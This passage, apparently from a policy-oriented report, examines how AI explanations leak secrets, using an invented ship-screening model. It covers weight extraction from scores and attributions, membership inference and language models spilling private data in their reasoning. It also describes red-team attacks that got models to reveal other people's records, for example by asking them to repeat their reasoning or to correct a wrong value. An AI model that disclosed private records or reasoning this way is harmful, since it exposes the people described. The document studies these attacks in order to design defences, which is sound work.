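Here b is the starting value, each w is a weight, and each x is 1 if the ship has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Five scores determine the five unknowns, provided no equation follows from the others. More generally, n + 1 suitable scores recover a model of this type with n inputs (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019, *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*).

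| Ship (invented example) | Score | ln(s / (1 − s)) | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.73 | 0.99 | |
| Without the intercept match | 0.18 | −1.52 | 2.5 |
| Without the transponder gap | 0.27 | −0.99 | 2.0 |
| Without the port history | 0.38 | −0.49 | 1.5 |
| Without the change of owner | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Each weight is the difference between the top row and the row for that input. Subtracting all four weights from 0.99 gives the starting value, −5.5. Two decimal places were enough because these scores lie in the middle of the range. They would not be enough for a ship with none of the features, because its score of 0.004 rounds to 0.00, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

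One full set of attributions reveals the weights faster still. If the baseline is a ship with none of the four features, the shares in log-odds are the weights. A gradient reveals them almost as directly. The gradient for input i is s(1 − s)wᵢ, so dividing it by s(1 − s), about 0.197 for this ship, gives the weight. Percentages such as "38 per cent intercept match" reveal only the ratios between the weights, but two suitable scores are enough to work out the rest.

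Rounding the scores to "low", "medium" and "high" hides the weights. Suppose low means below 0.25 and high means 0.5 or more. Of the 16 kinds of ship the model can distinguish, 11 score low, three medium and two high. A different model, with a starting value of −8 and weights of 4, 3, 2.4 and 0.6, gives the same 16 labels, so nobody could tell from the labels which model the agency uses.

The labels still reveal the rule. Both kinds of ship labelled high have the intercept match, the transponder gap and the port history, so a smuggler who keeps his transponder on will never be flagged. The rule also undoes the redaction in the owner's notice, because no ship without an intercept match scores above 0.18. Every medium or high label therefore means the agency linked an intercepted call to that ship.

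### Extraction from larger models

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed early on, in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, how much gradients help an attacker copy a model. They trained copies of image classifiers, using either the originals' outputs alone or their outputs and gradients. A copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without them. For two larger networks that classify colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad explanations helped the attacker practically as much as plain gradients.

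Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. Counterfactual explanations help attackers because each one marks a point just across the boundary between two outcomes. In one study, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93 per cent of cases from a census dataset. Another study recovered decision trees and random forests exactly. This is awkward for agencies because counterfactuals are also the type of explanation that suits a shipowner best.

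Attacks on complex models can take many more queries. One attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, on a photograph classifier, needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81 per cent accuracy, even with gradients. They decline to rank explanation methods by risk because the studies differ in what the attacker knows and how they measure success. But small models of tabular data look the most exposed, and they are also the easiest for a reviewer to read. Choosing a readable model for oversight therefore makes it more important to control who sees its numbers.

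### Finding out whose records trained a model

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If an agency trained a model on its past investigations, a successful attack would reveal whom it had investigated.

The attack works because a model often fits its training records more closely than other records. Training pushes the boundary between outcomes away from those records, so their gradients are small, meaning that small changes to them hardly affect the output. A record outside the training data is more likely to lie near the boundary, where some gradients are large. Shokri and colleagues measured the spread of the shares in each explanation, Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)², where φᵢ is the share of input i and φ̄ is the average share. They guessed that a record was in the training data if the spread fell below a threshold. An attacker can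 set the threshold by training a similar model on similar data.

They tested this on six datasets, with half of the test records taken from the training data, so a random guess would be right 50 per cent of the time. Attacks using gradient explanations beat guessing on shoppers' purchases, with 600 features per person, and on Texas hospital stays, with 6,170, but not on two sets of photographs, census records or records of diabetic patients. The Texas model classified 98 per cent of its training records correctly but only 52 per cent of new ones, so it had memorized a great deal. The census model was right 85 per cent of the time on both, so the attacker had little difference to detect.

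Explanations from SmoothGrad and from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, gave the attacker no advantage. Shokri and colleagues suspect that these explanations are safer but of lower quality, because both methods query the model with altered inputs unlike any real record. The LIME result is also weaker than it looks, because they tested LIME on smaller samples, and the gradient attack also failed on the smaller samples of purchase data.

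Example-based explanations leaked the most. They list the training records that most influenced an output, and a training record often influences the model's output for that same record. When Shokri and colleagues requested the five most influential records for every training record, the record itself was on the list for 21 per cent of the census data, 24 per cent of a set of dog and fish photographs and 63 per cent of the diabetic patients. It was on the list for every patient under ten, a tiny minority of the patients. By choosing queries that steered away from records already found, the researchers recovered 1,790 of 1,800 photographs, but only 4 to 5 per cent of each of the other two datasets.

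Newer attacks do better, but their results need careful reading. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers that identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the others. If 100 of 10,000 ships were in the training data, an attack with the higher detection rate would flag about 14 ships, only about four of which were in the data. A version without explanations also beat older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. *DeepLeak* (2026) covers 15 explanation methods and, according to Oksuz and colleagues, found up to 74.9 per cent more leakage than earlier attacks of this kind.

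The vessel model is nearly immune to membership inference, because a ship in its training data gets the same explanation as any other ship with the same features. But if an agency explained a decision by naming three earlier smugglers that the ship resembles, it would disclose training records without anyone having to attack the model.

An explanation can also expose the person it describes, whether or not that person was in the training data. One attack in the review used Shapley values to reconstruct customers' private inputs to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In the invented example, the intercept match's share on the attribution sheet reveals whether the agency had an intercept, since the share is 2.5 if it did and zero if it didn't. The agency should protect the sheet as securely as it protects the fact that the intercept exists.

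### Private data in a language model's reasoning

A language model may leave a secret out of its answer but still write it in its reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles and asked them whether to share particular details in situations like booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. Across eight reasoning models, between 19 and 78 per cent of the reasoning texts still contained private data, and seven of the models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of texts or fewer.

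The reasoning spilled into the answer 5.55 per cent of the time on average. In 24.7 per cent of cases, an attacker who added an instruction to repeat the reasoning obtained at least one private detail that was not in the extracted prompt. When three models were made to reason for six times as long, their answers protected private data about 10 percentage points more often, but private data appeared in their reasoning 12 points more often. An agency that stores reasoning in its decision records is therefore also storing the private data in that reasoning.

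Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested a set-up closer to an agency's, in which a model holds several people's records and is instructed to show each user only their own. All the records were synthetic. The study mainly tested Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The larger version of Apertus disclosed another person's identity number and diagnosis in 4 per cent of direct requests. When the user supplied a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, the figure was 95 per cent. An explicit rule against such corrections lowered it only to 88 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 models almost never disclosed data this way, so the risk depends on which model an agency chooses.

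Yes-or-no answers also leaked protected data. The larger Gemma 4 model correctly revealed whether another person was older than the user in 96 per cent of cases, and a filter that searches for names and numbers would not catch a "yes". In the four model families that could reason before answering, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

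A model's refusal to answer can reveal something about the information it withholds. Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75 per cent of people who had one and 25 per cent of those who didn't. If half the people had a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that a person had one from 50 to 75 per cent. Similarly, a model that answers "no intercepts" for most ships and "I can't discuss that" for a few reveals which ships probably have intercepts. It should give the same reply for every ship.

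### Training on secrets, or looking them up

The Pentagon already runs commercial models on classified networks, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to deploy more (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In March, MIT Technology Review had reported that the Pentagon also planned to let companies train models on classified data. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances for access. Training would produce separate military versions of the models, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

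Those controls address theft by outsiders and leaks back to the company, but they do less about government readers with different clearances. Software can check a document's marking and the reader's clearance before a model looks the document up. But if the model was trained on the document, the content is part of millions of weights that carry no markings, so the agency can't withhold one report's influence from one reader. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original report's warning of "unique security risks".

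The safest rule is to treat everything such a model writes as possibly containing the most sensitive material in its training data, and to show it only to readers cleared for all of that data. But this would make the model useless for drafting the shipowner's notice. The same caution applies to systems that ISOO calls "open", which may adapt to what their users type. If one analyst's questions about an intercept change the system, its answers to the next analyst may reflect those questions.

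### Coarser answers and limits on queries

Giving less detail is the defence that sacrifices the least. For the vessel, replacing scores with labels loses little faithfulness, because the labels are accurate, though less precise. The officer can still see that the ship would drop from high to medium without the gap, but she can no longer rank ships within a band. In *DeepLeak*, Oksuz and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for membership inference. Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3 per cent on average. Those figures are for image models and don't show that the same measures would stop extraction.

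Limiting queries does not make each explanation less faithful. It works against attacks that need millions of queries, but one set of attributions is enough to attack the vessel model. A vessel owner can also spread requests among several shell companies. The limits mainly hinder honest readers who need many answers, especially the inspector general, who has to query the model repeatedly to test it. The agency should therefore set different limits for different readers and exempt its reviewers.

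### Noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* guarantees that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only slightly. A random procedure M satisfies it with privacy loss ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a ship's record in the data as without it. This limits membership inference, so an attacker who wrongly labels 1 per cent of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7 per cent of members. Privacy losses add up over separate releases, so 20 releases at ε = 0.1 may have a total ε of 2, which raises the factor to 7.4. Many methods for training neural networks meet a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small constant to the maximum probability of each result.

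The guarantee reduces accuracy. Suppose the agency wants to publish the number of correct flags from its invented trial, which was 15. One ship can change that count by at most 1, so the agency must add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published figure would be off by 1 on average, which is harmless. At ε = 0.1, it would be off by 10 on average, and readers might see 5 or 25.

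Adding noise to an attribution can also draw an officer's attention to the wrong fact. If the agency added noise with an average size of 1 to each of the vessel's shares, port history would outrank the transponder gap in about 38 per cent of explanations, even though port history's true share is smaller. Anyone who could request the same explanation 100 times could average out most of the noise, so the agency would have to generate each explanation once and reissue that version.

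An agency can instead add the noise during training. The guarantee then covers the training records no matter how many explanations the agency releases, as long as those explanations come only from the finished model. But in one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, practical settings made both the model's classifications and its explanations substantially worse. The method also doesn't protect the model's weights or the ship that an explanation is about.

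Noise without such a guarantee may provide very little protection. In another study in the review, adding simple noise to the explanations lowered the accuracy of the stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

### Filters before retrieval, and separate versions

An access filter checks the reader's clearance before the system searches, so the language model never receives a document that the reader is not allowed to see. This is much stronger than instructing the model not to reveal restricted information, which failed in most of the models that Otroshi Shahreza tested. Editing the model's reasoning before it answers is also weaker than filtering. When Green and colleagues replaced private details in the reasoning, privacy improved by 3.13 points on average, but the models became 8.13 points worse at sharing what they should.

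Filtering can also make explanations less faithful, an effect neither study measured. If a port officer without the right clearance asked about the invented vessel, the filter would remove the intercept and the model would return 0.18. The officer would then read a sound explanation of why the ship is not suspicious while a patrol boat was on its way to board it. The agency can prevent this by calculating the score once, with all the inputs, and using the filtered system only to draft text from facts already approved for that reader.

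Writing a separate explanation for each clearance level gives each reader as much as they are allowed to see, but it takes more staff time and lets people compare versions. If a partner navy's version gives the three unclassified shares and another version gives the total, anyone with both can subtract to find the classified fourth share. The agency should derive every version from the same full rationale and check the versions against each other. It also has to control stored copies, because limiting queries doesn't stop people from forwarding an explanation.

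### A test before release

Before releasing a type of explanation, an agency should write down who will read it, what the reader already knows, how many explanations the reader can collect, and what loss is acceptable. The answers for the vessel differ widely.

| Reader (invented example) | Already knows | Can collect | Acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening officer | That an intercept exists | Every rationale on her route | The weights, but not the training records |
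| Partner navy | Port and transponder data | One version for every flag | That secret sources exist |
| Shipowner | His ships' movements and records | 20 notices, or more if owners share them | The allegation and the facts he can rebut |
| Inspector general | Whatever is in the decision record | As many as she needs | All of it, on accredited systems |

In the shipowner's row, the agency gives up secrecy, because a shipowner can learn much of the rule from a few counterfactual notices. The agency should accept that loss so that he has something to challenge.

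Someone should then take the role of a reader and try to extract more information than the acceptable loss. Oksuz and colleagues recommend running the attack with and without the explanation to isolate what the explanation adds. They also advise reporting how many cases the attacker can identify with few false alarms, since an attack that does poorly on average can still completely expose a few people.

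Suppose the tester plays an owner who knows the model's rule and the three unclassified facts about each of 1,000 invented ships. Half of the ships have an intercept match, and she has to identify them. The agency boarded 100 ships, all because of flags, and another 100 have medium scores.

| What the tester sees (invented example) | Ships she gets right | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|
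| Boardings only | 600 | |
| Boardings and labels | 700 | 10 points |
| Boardings and scores to two decimals | 1,000 | 40 points |

If the agency had set a limit of 5 points, it could not release the scores or the labels to owners. Even without them, the tester is certain about the 100 ships that the agency boarded, because the model flags only ships with a match. No change to the wording can fix that, so the agency would have to board some ships for other reasons, such as random inspection, so that a boarding no longer proves that someone was listening.
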